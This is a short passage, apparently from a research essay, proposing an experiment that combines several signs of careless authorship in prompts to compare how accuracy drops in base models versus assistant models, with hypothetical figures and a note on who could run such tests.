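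Combining changes to the prompt further tests the text-prediction explanation. In the earlier example of careful and careless authors, suppose a base model starts with a weight of 0.3 on careful authors. One sign of carelessness lowers its accuracy from 62% to 54%, and a second lowers it only to 51%. For an assistant that starts at 0.98, the first sign lowers accuracy from 89% to 87%, the second to 80% and the third to 67%. Each further sign should therefore do less harm in the base model, but at first do more in the assistant. Testing one change at a time would miss this pattern, and might make the assistant seem almost unaffected by signs of carelessness.

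Outside researchers can run the experiment on open models that have a public base version. For the strongest commercial assistants, the companies would have to run it themselves or give researchers access to the base models.
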